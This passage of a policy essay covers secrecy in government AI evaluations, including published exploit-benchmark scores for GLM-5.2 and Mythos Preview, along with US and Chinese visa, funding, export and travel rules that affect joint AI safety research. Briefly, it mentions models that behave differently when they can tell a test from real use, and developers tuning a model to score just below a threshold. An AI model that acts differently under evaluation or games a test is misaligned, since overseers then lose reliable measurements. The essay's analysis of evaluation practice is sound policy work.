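The report on GLM-5.2 shows what outsiders can do with a published result. One of its tests, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. There are 16 possible flags, ranging from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4 percent of the flags. The same table lists 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview, so even after the reported halt, CAISI published a hacking score for the model that had caused the alarm.

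A laboratory in Shanghai that doubted CAISI's GLM-5.2 results could rerun the test. The laboratory could download the model and the tasks, and CAISI describes the compressed version, hardware and settings it used. CAISI had also checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. The Mythos Preview results are harder to check because CAISI tested that model with some safeguards off, and few people have access to it in that form.

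| Result | Who can read it | Who can repeat it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2's published score | Anyone | Anyone with enough computing power | Z.ai, other testers or any careful reader |
| Mythos Preview's published score | Anyone | Anthropic and testers it gives access to | Mostly the same people |
| A score on the NSA's classified benchmark | Cleared officials, and any developers and researchers they choose to tell | Cleared testers with access to the model | People who have seen the tasks, perhaps not including the developer |

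The last row follows from the June order and ordinary classification rules. The framework might give developers more than this, but outsiders can't tell while it is secret.

Being able to correct a result matters because these scores are less reliable than they look. UK AISI and CAISI's report on Kimi K3 gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4 percent in the report CAISI had released six days earlier. The gap is larger than CAISI's stated error of 0.9 points, and the later page, updated in August, does not explain it. A change in setup could easily be responsible. CAISI also disclosed that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent without a special prompt from Z.ai, and that its own scores on a common programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. CAISI could notice the second problem only because the other evaluators had published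 their scores. The NSA will have no outside scores to compare with its own unless it shares its tasks.

### The case for secrecy and the reply to it

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for secrecy in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that American AI laboratories guarded their work so badly that they were in effect giving it to China. He wanted to protect both the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, and the research insights behind them, which he thought could be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. He called for data centers with no outside connection, strict vetting of staff and, in time, government protection, because he doubted that a company could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service on its own. He also argued that secrecy would help safety, because a country with a comfortable lead could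 spend some months making a dangerous system safe, but not if a rival had just stolen its model.

If he is right, the government should help companies closely guard weights and training methods. But a test score is neither, and knowing that Mythos Preview captured 57 percent of the flags does not help anyone copy it.

The details behind a score are more sensitive than the score itself. The record of a successful test may contain a working attack on software that millions of people have not yet patched. Criminals can use a good description of how testers got the most out of a model to do the same. A developer that knows the government's exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

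Even a summary of test results can help an attacker choose tools. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. The model's maker was about to release it for anyone to download. The report could help a criminal, but it could also help a hospital decide how urgently to fix its systems, and the criminal could have learned much the same by trying the model.

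Supporters of openness reply that testers can publish their methods and overall results while withholding the dangerous details. CAISI did this in July, when it reported how often GLM-5.2 answered a private set of sensitive biology questions but did not publish the questions.

In October it did something similar with the data company Scale AI. Their chemistry test, DualChem, has 600 questions on topics with both beneficial and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), about 30 frontier models were right roughly half the time, and the best about two thirds of the time. They usually answered even after identifying a question as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them, an ordinary scientific precaution that would make sense even without foreign rivals.

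NIST is also still publishing methods. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. Anyone, including a tester in China, can read the draft and point out mistakes.

A weakness of this approach is that anyone who sees only the method and the average score has to trust that the hidden questions were good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to relying on faith in institutions where verifiable evidence is possible, and an average over secret questions is only partly verifiable. American scientists with clearances could inspect the questions and vouch for them, which might reassure Congress but would probably do little to reassure the Chinese government.

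### The NSA and the cryptographers

The NSA had a similar dispute with academic scientists in the 1970s, when it dominated American work on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. The next summer an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers on cryptography at an upcoming conference might break arms export rules. The NSA denied having sent him. Stanford's lawyers worried about two graduate students due to speak at the conference, so Hellman presented their work himself.

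In 1978 the US government used the Invention Secrecy Act to impose a secrecy order on George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. It withdrew the order within a few months, after the university protested. The same year, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to use the arms export rules to make private scientists get permission before publishing on cryptography.

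Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group of academics and an NSA representative recommended that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and authors were free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some authors took part, and the NSA seldom objected. Public-key cryptography went on to protect online banking and shopping. It also protected the messages of many people the NSA would have liked to monitor, so the agency had been right that publication would make its work harder.

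The Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that NIST's predecessor adopted in 1977, is a closer parallel to a classified AI test. IBM designed it with advice from the NSA, and the reasons for parts of the design were secret. Critics suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in the cipher's substitution tables, which scramble the message. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new way of attacking ciphers and found that the tables resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, later confirmed that his team had known about the attack in 1974. They had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because the attack would have worked on many other ciphers.

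The critics had been wrong about the tables, and the NSA had had a good reason for its silence. But the critics were right that the key was too short, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found one in under three days. Outsiders could settle both questions because the cipher was public, even though the reasoning behind it was not. With the AI benchmark, the NSA is keeping both the test and the reasoning behind it secret.

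## Visa, travel and collaboration rules in the United States and China

Most AI safety research is unclassified, but scientists in the United States and China who want to collaborate on it still have to deal with visa officers, funders, export lawyers, cloud companies and the Chinese authorities who decide which researchers may travel. A hypothetical project shows how these rules interact. A doctoral student in computer science at Tsinghua University wants to spend six months with a research group at an American university. They plan to test whether an open-weight model behaves better when it can tell a test from real use. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computer science, pays for the group's work, and the team hopes to present the results at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences.

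None of the US or Chinese rules that apply to a joint project seems to exempt AI safety research as such. When a rule allows the project, it is usually because the work is public or because nobody involved is on a restriction list.

### The visa

The student would probably apply for a J-1 visa, which covers visiting researchers. The consular officer would first have to consider Proclamation 10043, which Trump signed in May 2020. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present ties to any institution that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy, a policy of moving technology between civilian and military use. Its stated purpose is to stop China from using some of its students as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property." The proclamation has no end date. Biden left it in force, and Trump apparently has too since returning to office.

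The proclamation exempts undergraduates and people in fields that the State Department judges to be of no use to the strategy. AI is unlikely to be one of those fields. The department has never published a list of the fields or the institutions, so applicants have to guess from other people's refusals. Beihang University, which does a great deal of aerospace work for the Chinese military, is almost certainly covered. Tsinghua also does some defense research, and its students can't be sure whether it is covered. Past study counts, so a student who moved to Tsinghua after a first degree at Beihang would still have a tie to Beihang.

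An eligible student may also face an additional security check, which consulates use for sensitive fields. The check has no deadline, so the dates of a six-month visit can pass before it is finished. Since June 2025, consulates have also told student and exchange applicants to make their social media accounts public so that officers can look for security threats. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields." Trump softened this position within weeks and later spoke of admitting 600,000 Chinese students. But the government never said publicly which fields were critical, and students deciding where to apply still have to consider the risk that their visas will be revoked.

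The student from Beijing would need a work visa, usually an H-1B, to be hired by the American group after graduation. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for people outside the United States, for an initial twelve months, with exceptions in the national interest. The payment is a poor example of securitization because it applied to every nationality and its main aim was to protect American workers from cheaper labor.

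### Conditions on federal money

Even with a visa, a student can join a grant-funded project only if the grant's terms allow it. The United States and China have had a science cooperation agreement since 1979, but it offers little help with AI research. When the two governments renewed it for five years in December 2024, American negotiators narrowed it to basic research between government agencies. It now excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI, because the US government did not want the agreement to help China develop them. The agreement neither forbids nor protects AI projects with Chinese universities such as Tsinghua.

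The SAFE Research Act, the harshest proposal in Congress, did not become law. The House included it in its version of the defense bill for fiscal year 2026. The act would have stopped federal agencies from supporting researchers who collaborate with "foreign adversaries." According to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025), it would have looked back over five years and counted study abroad and conference participation as collaboration. A professor could therefore have lost funding for attending a workshop that broke no rule at the time. The Association of American Universities opposed the act, and universities complained that it was "not marked up or carefully debated at all," according to the American Institute of Physics. Negotiators left it out of the final text, which Trump signed in December 2025 (McKenzie, *Annual defense law includes research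 security measures*).

Later proposals take much the same approach. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, a bill introduced in 2026, would bar the use of federal awards for research with any entity on a US restricted list or with individuals associated with such an entity. On May 29, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed to stop recipients from spending federal awards on collaboration with a wide range of countries (Zhang, *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, 2026). Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed rule would fundamentally impact federal grant and financial assistance framework* (2026) quotes the categories, which include any "foreign adversary" and any "country of particular concern."

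The law firm Schwabe, in *New grant regulations from OMB*, compares the proposed OMB rule to the Wolf Amendment, a 2011 law that bars NASA from funding bilateral work with China. The rule would extend that kind of limit to the whole government, including travel and overhead costs. The proposal drew nearly half a million public comments. The Washington Post analyzed 50,000 of them and found about 88 percent negative, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), a summary of the Post's story in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A stopgap funding law pushed the start date from October to December, and the rule was still not final in late November.

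NSF's own plan matters most to the Tsinghua student. In a letter of July 8, 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, NSF announced that grantees could no longer use its money for research with organizations on US restricted lists, or with their employees. Senior researchers on a grant could not hold a position at such an organization or take its money. NSF had previously let universities manage the risk case by case, but it now considers that insufficient. The letter makes no exception for safety or basic research. The fundamental research exclusion doesn't help, because it limits secrecy and export controls, not an agency's choice of what to fund.

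Accounts differ on how much of Chinese science the lists cover. *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists, quotes the journal Science as describing the coverage as "nearly all Chinese research institutions." The Chinese medical site DXY (2026), in *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规*, checked the public lists and found Beihang, Northwestern Polytechnical, Sichuan and Sun Yat-sen universities, among others. It did not find Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang listed under their own names. If DXY is right, the ban would not apply to several of China's strongest AI universities, though it would still exclude co-authors from Huawei or SenseTime.

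NSF has not defined "collaboration," and universities have begun to interpret it cautiously. The University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* puts the university's NSF funding at $37.3 million for fiscal year 2026 and tells staff that the university must comply to keep it. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *General Research Security Requirements* tells researchers not to assume that their longstanding publication practices will remain permissible. It does not expect them to check all twelve of the government's restricted-party lists themselves, and urges them to consult the institute's research security team before any international collaboration. The law firm Steptoe's *New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks* points to the False Claims Act, under which a university could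 be sued for wrongly certifying compliance. According to R&D World, NASA has already raised that possibility with some grantees over the Wolf Amendment. Given these risks, compliance officers will probably advise against some collaborations that the NSF rule might well allow.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called it "straightforward" to deny federal money for work with Chinese organizations that threaten national security. He has a practical point, because a funder can check a name against a list fairly easily but can hardly find out what a visitor learned in six months of conversation. In reply, Science and Technology Daily's *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026) argues that two of the main lists do not themselves prohibit scientific cooperation. The newspaper belongs to China's science ministry, but it is correct about this.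 The Commerce Department's Entity List, for example, controls what Americans may ship to an organization, and NSF would use it to decide whose employees an American may write a paper with.

NSF has since retreated a little. After more than 3,000 comments, it issued revised guidance on October 28 that no longer follows the OMB proposal, a change welcomed by FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies. Van Deelen (2026), in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*, described this as walking back a plan, and the change does seem provisional, as the title suggests. The limits on foreign partners are still in the draft. In early December, research groups warned that these limits could discourage collaborations that benefit the United States, according to McKenzie (2026), in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*.

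| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on the Tsinghua project |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE Research Act | Dropped from the defense bill in December 2025 | None, though it would probably have ended the project |
| NSF ban on listed organizations | Proposed, after revisions | Probably none, if Tsinghua is unlisted and "collaboration" has a narrow meaning |
| OMB rule on listed countries | Proposed | Would probably end it, whatever the student's university |
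| Limits on Pentagon-funded basic research with certain Chinese institutions | In force, extended for a year in the 2026 defense law | None without Pentagon money |
| Wolf Amendment | In force since 2011 | None without NASA money |

The last two rules in the table explicitly allow exceptions. AIP reports that the defense law preserves case-by-case waivers of the Pentagon limits. Under the Wolf Amendment, NASA can proceed with an activity after consulting the FBI and certifying to Congress that it poses no security risk. NASA did this to let researchers it funds apply for moon samples from China's Chang'e-5 mission. Officials could approve a safety project by either route if one of them were willing to take responsibility for it.

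### Export law inside the laboratory

Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export, and it can happen when a visitor reads a design document or listens to a colleague explain one. The rule is meant to stop people from learning in an American office what a company could not legally send to China. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so universities employ specialists to review foreign visitors' projects.

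The reviewer first asks whether the technology is subject to the rules at all. Published material is not, so the student can work with the open-weight model, the public papers about it and any publicly downloadable test, such as *Cybench*. The fundamental research exclusion normally also exempts results that the group intends to publish. Ordinary use of a computer cluster is allowed too, because running a program on an advanced chip does not reveal how the chip is made.

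If a developer lends the group an unreleased model, the exclusion may not cover it, because the exclusion protects the results of open research and doesn't automatically extend to confidential technology used in that research. If the contract lets the developer block publication or bar foreign nationals, the group may lose the exclusion for that work altogether. The reviewer then has to classify the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list, but four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce that rule. Much AI software probably needs no license today, but the university has to decide that itself and is responsible for any mistake, so it might find it easier to give the student a different project.

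Since 2022 the Commerce Department has controlled exports of certain tools for creating and delivering software that breaks into computers. These controls might cover an unpublished scaffold for hacking tests that helps a model write and launch working attacks. The rules make exceptions for reporting software flaws and responding to attacks, which are perhaps the closest thing to a safety exemption in American export law. It is unclear whether testing a model's hacking ability counts as either.

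### Computing power and company accounts

While the student is in America, the group can share its computers and its accounts with AI companies, but much of this access ends when the student returns to China. OpenAI cut off access to its API from China in 2024, and Anthropic does not offer its models there. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by firms from China and other unsupported regions, wherever they operate. It argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to hand over data, and that they could use its models to train competing ones. It announced no exception for safety research. The ownership rule would not apply to a Tsinghua student, who is not a company, but it would apply to a co-author at a Chinese firm's Singapore office.

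If the project compared the open-weight model with Claude, the American partners would have to run the tests on Claude. A joint team that wants both sides to check every result is mostly limited to models that anyone can download, which are some months behind the best models. Companies are entitled to choose their customers, and the copying of their models is a real commercial threat. A university evaluation team asking a few thousand questions poses a much smaller threat, but a company can't easily distinguish it from a competitor that has just begun asking many millions.

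Renting computing power has also become harder. Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips had been using them in data centers in other countries, but a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, blocks much of that access. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement appears to depend on the amount of computing power and who receives it, so it would apply to safety tests as well as training runs.

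The rule will probably affect the student only indirectly, because an evaluation uses a tiny fraction of the computing power that training needs and a university is not an obvious target. For example, a data center owner in Malaysia who has to monitor how much capacity goes to Chinese customers may decide not to serve any. Still, for anyone who wants to slow China's frontier models without stopping scientists from talking to each other, this is one of the better-aimed restrictions, because it restricts a scarce physical resource rather than papers or people.

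### The NeurIPS dispute

The NeurIPS conference became an obstacle to collaboration for a few days in 2026. On March 23, the American foundation that runs it published a handbook that tied submissions to US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government database that included dozens of Chinese organizations, and its wording suggested that they and their collaborators could not take part, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Caixin Global's *Top AI conference tightens sanctions compliance, snaring Chinese tech giants* (2026) names Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision among the companies affected. All four are on a Treasury list that prohibits Americans from trading their shares but doesn't restrict anyone from reviewing their papers.

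The China Computer Federation, the country's main association of computer scientists, responded on March 25 by asking Chinese researchers not to submit or review papers for NeurIPS. The China Association for Science and Technology accused the organizers of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange," as quoted in The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). Both bodies withdrew travel funding for the conference. Nan Jiang, a University of Illinois professor who had reviewed for NeurIPS since 2020, declined to review this time.

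NeurIPS then apologized, blaming a miscommunication with its legal team and saying it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. The new link led to a narrower list of people and companies under US sanctions, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The corrected policy still has no exception for any subject, including safety, but it applies to far fewer researchers.

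Even the correct rule leaves unclear how much someone may contribute to a sanctioned party's paper. According to Caixin Global, the Treasury said in 2004 that ordinary peer review and copyediting are lawful, but that substantially rewriting a paper or co-authoring it with a sanctioned party might not be. A reviewer can presumably suggest a better experiment, but may not be allowed to help design it.

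The Tsinghua student would probably have been eligible under either version of the policy. The Chinese response could have done more damage by cutting funding for the trip.

### Permission to leave China

The 2026 conference was scheduled for Sydney, so the student would not need a second American visa but would still have to leave China. In March 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, for fear of leaks, theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. By May 2026 some of them needed permission to travel anywhere abroad, as Bloomberg first reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) describes approval requirements for people in advanced AI work at companies such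 as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and presents them as an extension of older limits on other key personnel.

The Chinese government has not published criteria for whose overseas travel it restricts. According to Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* (2026), officials choose people for their relevance to national technology priorities rather than by job title alone. Those covered include startup founders and senior researchers. A doctoral student is probably too junior to be covered, but has no list to check. The student's supervisor may well be covered, especially one who also runs a company. The company Z.ai, for example, whose models CAISI tested in July, grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory.

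In late September, Bloomberg reported that authorities had extended the rule to families, telling some important people in AI and chips that their spouses and children also need approval before traveling abroad (summarized in Korean in Jeong, 2026, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*). The purpose is presumably to make researchers more likely to return from conferences abroad, since they are more likely to do so when they travel alone. Accepting a senior post in Chinese AI can now also limit where one's children go to school.

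China also changed its written law. Regulations in force since September 15 let the government stop citizens from leaving if they engage in illegal activities that threaten national or industrial security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026). Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) describes the targets more loosely as people officials consider a potential threat to technology security. The state newspaper China Daily, as quoted in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), says the rules are meant to protect "national sovereignty, security and development interests," and refers to people suspected of breaking export or technology trade rules, which is a low threshold. Miles Zheng, a Beijing resident quoted in the same story, felt no panic until social media filled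 with warnings about the September 15 date.

The regulations may also make it harder for the American group to help the student with Chinese exit and entry paperwork. They prohibit foreign institutions from providing exit and entry services as intermediaries inside China, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *China's new exit and entry regulation*. It would be safer for the student to handle that paperwork.

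China restricts AI engineers' travel for much the same reasons that American officials give for guarding US laboratories. Engineers who know which training methods failed can save a competitor months of work without taking any files, and foreign companies offer them a lot of money. The permit system does little to distinguish that knowledge from what a safety researcher would want to share, such as why a test gave a misleading result. Officials also have reason to refuse harmless trips, because they can expect trouble if they approve one that goes wrong but no blame for refusing.

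### What the student may take along

China also controls technology itself, separately from the people who know it. Its 2020 Export Control Law applies when a Chinese citizen gives a controlled item to a foreigner, even if nothing crosses the border, much like the American rule on deemed exports. A separate catalogue lists technologies that need an export license or may not be exported at all, and since 2020 it has included some AI methods, such as personalized recommendation. Outbound investment rules that took effect on July 1, 2026, also limit sending technical staff abroad, or providing guidance and training there, when the underlying technology may not be exported. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* treats these limits as part of the same effort to keep AI talent at home. They seem aimed at companies that move their engineers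 to places like Singapore, but a Chinese developer that wanted to lend an engineer to a joint safety test would still need to read them carefully.

The data rules restrict the project less. Chinese law requires a government security assessment before anyone sends "important data" abroad, broadly defined as data that could endanger national security, the economy or public health if it leaked. For some years this made researchers nervous about sharing almost anything. In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, exempted data produced in international academic cooperation, as long as it contains no personal information or important data. It also said that organizations need not treat data as important unless the authorities have notified them or publicly designated it as such. A file of test questions and a model's answers should normally qualify for the exemption,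 but a file of real conversations between the model and its Chinese users probably would not.

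## What the restrictions have done to joint research

Most of the rules that would affect the Tsinghua student date from 2020 or later, but the best count of joint AI safety papers, by Bucknall and colleagues, stops in 2022 because the data for 2023 and 2024 were incomplete. In that count, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American safety researchers' largest foreign partner. The data came from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that sorts research papers by subject and by the countries where the authors work. A paper with authors in Berkeley, Beijing and Oxford counts once for China and once for Britain, so the national shares overlap.

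ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports an especially big jump in safety papers in 2023, although they were still a tiny part of AI research. When a field grows that fast, the number of joint papers can rise while their share of American work falls. ETO has since published safety figures for individual institutions up to 2024, but there seems to be no published count of US–China safety papers after 2022. Without one, we can't measure whether researchers in the two countries now do more or less safety work together than they did then.

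### What paper counts can show

Even a complete count would depend on its definitions. ETO had to write its own definition of AI safety research because the field has no agreed one. Counting by institutional address also misses a lot of contact. If the Tsinghua student lists only the American university on a paper, the paper counts as purely American. *Creating and Connecting US and China Science* estimates that Chinese-born researchers working in the United States contributed to 27 percent of American papers in 2018, and that researchers who had returned to China after working in America contributed to 38 percent of Chinese papers. Both figures far exceed the share of papers usually counted as joint.

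The closest newer count covers research on bias in AI systems, which overlaps with safety. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that, of 389 papers with American contributors, 13 were joint work with China, compared with 29 with Britain, 17 with Canada and 14 with Germany. These totals can't show whether collaboration rose or fell, but China's fourth place suggests that its lead in safety co-authorship does not extend to every related subject.

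For AI as a whole, the two countries remain each other's main partners. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025), which also uses ETO data, puts their joint output at more than 46,000 papers in a decade, more than any other pair of countries. But growth has slowed. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford figures showing that joint AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021. It also finds that the share of machine learning papers with authors in more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024, and links this to less work between China and the United States. This is the closest thing to evidence of a recent decline, but it comes from national totals and doesn't separate politics from other causes.

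### The China Initiative

An earlier campaign, mostly in other sciences, provides better evidence on causes. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop economic espionage. A few months earlier the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, had begun investigating scientists' undisclosed foreign ties. Many of the resulting cases against academics concerned Chinese positions or funding they had left off grant forms, and few involved espionage charges. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was arrested in January 2021, and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. The Justice Department ended the initiative in early 2022.

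Several studies have measured what happened to the scientists. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts et al., 2024) covers American life scientists, and *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin et al., 2025) covers researchers in China. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon et al., 2024) covers both countries from 2016, when hostility to China became prominent in Trump's first presidential campaign. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports a survey of researchers of Chinese origin at American universities.

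| Study | People studied | Comparison group | Main result | Last year of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 American life scientists with co-authors in China | 78,086 with other foreign co-authors | 10 percent fewer citations | 2021 |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China with close American ties | 17,858 with close European ties | 6 percent fewer citations | 2021 |
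| Flynn and colleagues, students | Ethnically Chinese students in a sample of 129,223 doctoral students | The other students in the sample | 15 percent less likely to enter an American program | 2019 |
| Flynn and colleagues, scientists | 45,177 ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States | 228,139 other scientists there | 8 percent fewer papers | 2019 |
| Xie and colleagues | 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin | None | 65 percent worried about collaborating with China | 2022 |

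All but the survey use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar group that the policy did not target. In the life sciences study, the papers a scientist with Chinese co-authors published in a year together collected an average of 384 citations if they came out before the investigations and 147 if they came out afterward. For scientists with other foreign co-authors, the average fell from 114 to 48. Both averages fell mostly because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. On a logarithmic scale, the drops were 0.96 and 0.87, so the scientists with Chinese co-authors lost about 9 percent more. Adjusting for earlier output and ethnicity raises the difference to about 10 percent.

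The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they had before 2018. The number of papers hardly changed, but the work lost citations, and the method can't explain why. The work may have become less useful, or other scientists may have avoided citing it.

Researchers in China who lost American co-authors found others elsewhere, but the replacements had weaker citation records. Aghion and colleagues also found that the loss of papers in top journals was about four times what the Americans' share of authorship would predict. This suggests that the American contribution was often hard to replace, although Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that a similar study by Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect.

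New partnerships suffered more than old ones. The chance that a researcher in China published with a new or short-term American co-author fell by 1.8 percentage points relative to the comparison group, while the chance of publishing with a long-term one rose by 1.5 points. In the 12 interviews that Jia and colleagues conducted, many American life scientists were reluctant to start anything new with Chinese institutions, even though they could legally continue working with them, because a reporting mistake might bring an investigation. Most possible partnerships in AI safety would be new because the field is young, so this caution may affect it more than an older science.

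American universities also attracted fewer of the students who might have formed those partnerships. Flynn and colleagues tracked doctoral students through public CVs and inferred their ethnicity from their names. Enrollment fell most among students from top-ranked universities, and many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities became 4 percent less likely to take their first job in the United States.

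Flynn and colleagues found no significant loss of productivity among scientists in China who had relied on American research, even though Chinese papers were citing less of it, especially recent and important work. This seems to conflict with the losses that Aghion and colleagues found in China, but the two studies defined reliance differently. Flynn and colleagues used whose papers a scientist cited, while Aghion and colleagues used co-authorship. A researcher in Beijing can keep reading American papers after losing an American co-author. Flynn and colleagues' data also end two years earlier, which may be too soon to show some of the damage.

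None of these effect sizes carries over directly to AI safety. NIH funds little AI safety research, and Flynn and colleagues pooled computing with ten other fields. Aghion and colleagues included computer science but judged quality partly by journals, while AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. The survey is more relevant in one respect, because engineers and computer scientists were more likely than most respondents to consider avoiding federal grants. But it doesn't identify safety researchers, and its respondents were volunteers. Xie and colleagues warn that both of the survey's likely biases would exaggerate the harm.

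The studies also measure only the harm done by the investigations. China had obtained American technology by espionage and by pressing companies to hand it over, and none of the studies estimates how much of this the investigations prevented. They can show that the campaign damaged legitimate research, but not whether its benefits outweighed that damage.

### Where leading AI researchers work

Figures published in 2025 and 2026 seem to conflict on whether the United States is losing Chinese AI researchers. Among the leading researchers tracked by the think tank Carnegie China, the share working in China rose from 27 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46 to 34 percent, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). The study counted researchers as leading if they had a paper accepted at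 NeurIPS, and traced the careers of more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors from histories they supplied.

Those percentages describe where people work at a given time, not where they started their careers. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites data from The Economist showing that half of the presenters at the 2025 conference began their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. Some of those presenters now work in California.

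Retention is a different measure again, because it follows people who have already moved. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes an enduring American strength built on Chinese talent. This is compatible with the Carnegie China result. For example, if 100 Chinese researchers work in America and all of them stay, while 500 new graduates take jobs in Beijing, the United States loses nobody but China's share of the field rises.

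According to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey. The comparison is presumably with Americans working in China. The ratio counts only migrants, so it leaves out the Chinese researchers who never left home, who account for much of China's growth.

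Carnegie China attributes the shift partly to jobs in China's AI industry and partly to tighter American visa rules, but doesn't measure how much each contributed. It also found that the share of AI researchers in the United States whose first degree is from a Chinese university had risen by four percentage points. American laboratories therefore still employ many people with the language and contacts to work with colleagues in China. These figures don't separate safety researchers from other AI researchers. They also don't measure collaboration, since researchers in either country may or may not have co-authors abroad.

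### Law, fear, the pandemic and China's independence

Legal bars were probably not the main reason for the declines before 2020. Flynn and colleagues found that enrollment and citations began to fall in 2016, two years before the main government measures. Prior research found no rise in visa refusals for Chinese students. The decline also affected ethnically Chinese students educated outside China, and scientists in America with no Chinese co-authors, grants or former addresses. Applications from Chinese students fell sharply at a university in a Republican-leaning state but not at one in a Democratic-leaning state, and students apply before any visa officer is involved. (That comparison covers only two universities.)

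These results do not show that today's laws are harmless, because the data end in 2019 and cover neither Proclamation 10043 nor the Chinese travel permits. A formal ban can also end a project even if the researchers are not afraid. There seems to be no comparable study of any rule introduced since 2025, and the NSF and OMB limits have not taken effect.

Fear fits the earlier evidence better, though Flynn and colleagues infer it mainly by ruling out other causes. A 2021 survey of scientists at top American universities, cited by Aghion and colleagues, supports it more directly. Of those who had recently done research involving China, 16 percent had ended or suspended a collaboration early. The most common reason was that they wanted to distance themselves from Chinese partners because of the China Initiative. Monica Bertagnolli, then director of NIH, later acknowledged that government actions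 had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, as quoted in *Pandora's Box*.

The effects of fear are hard to separate completely from those of the law. Among the respondents who told Xie and colleagues that they meant to avoid federal grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. A disclosure rule permits collaboration, but severe penalties for errors on the form can still discourage it.

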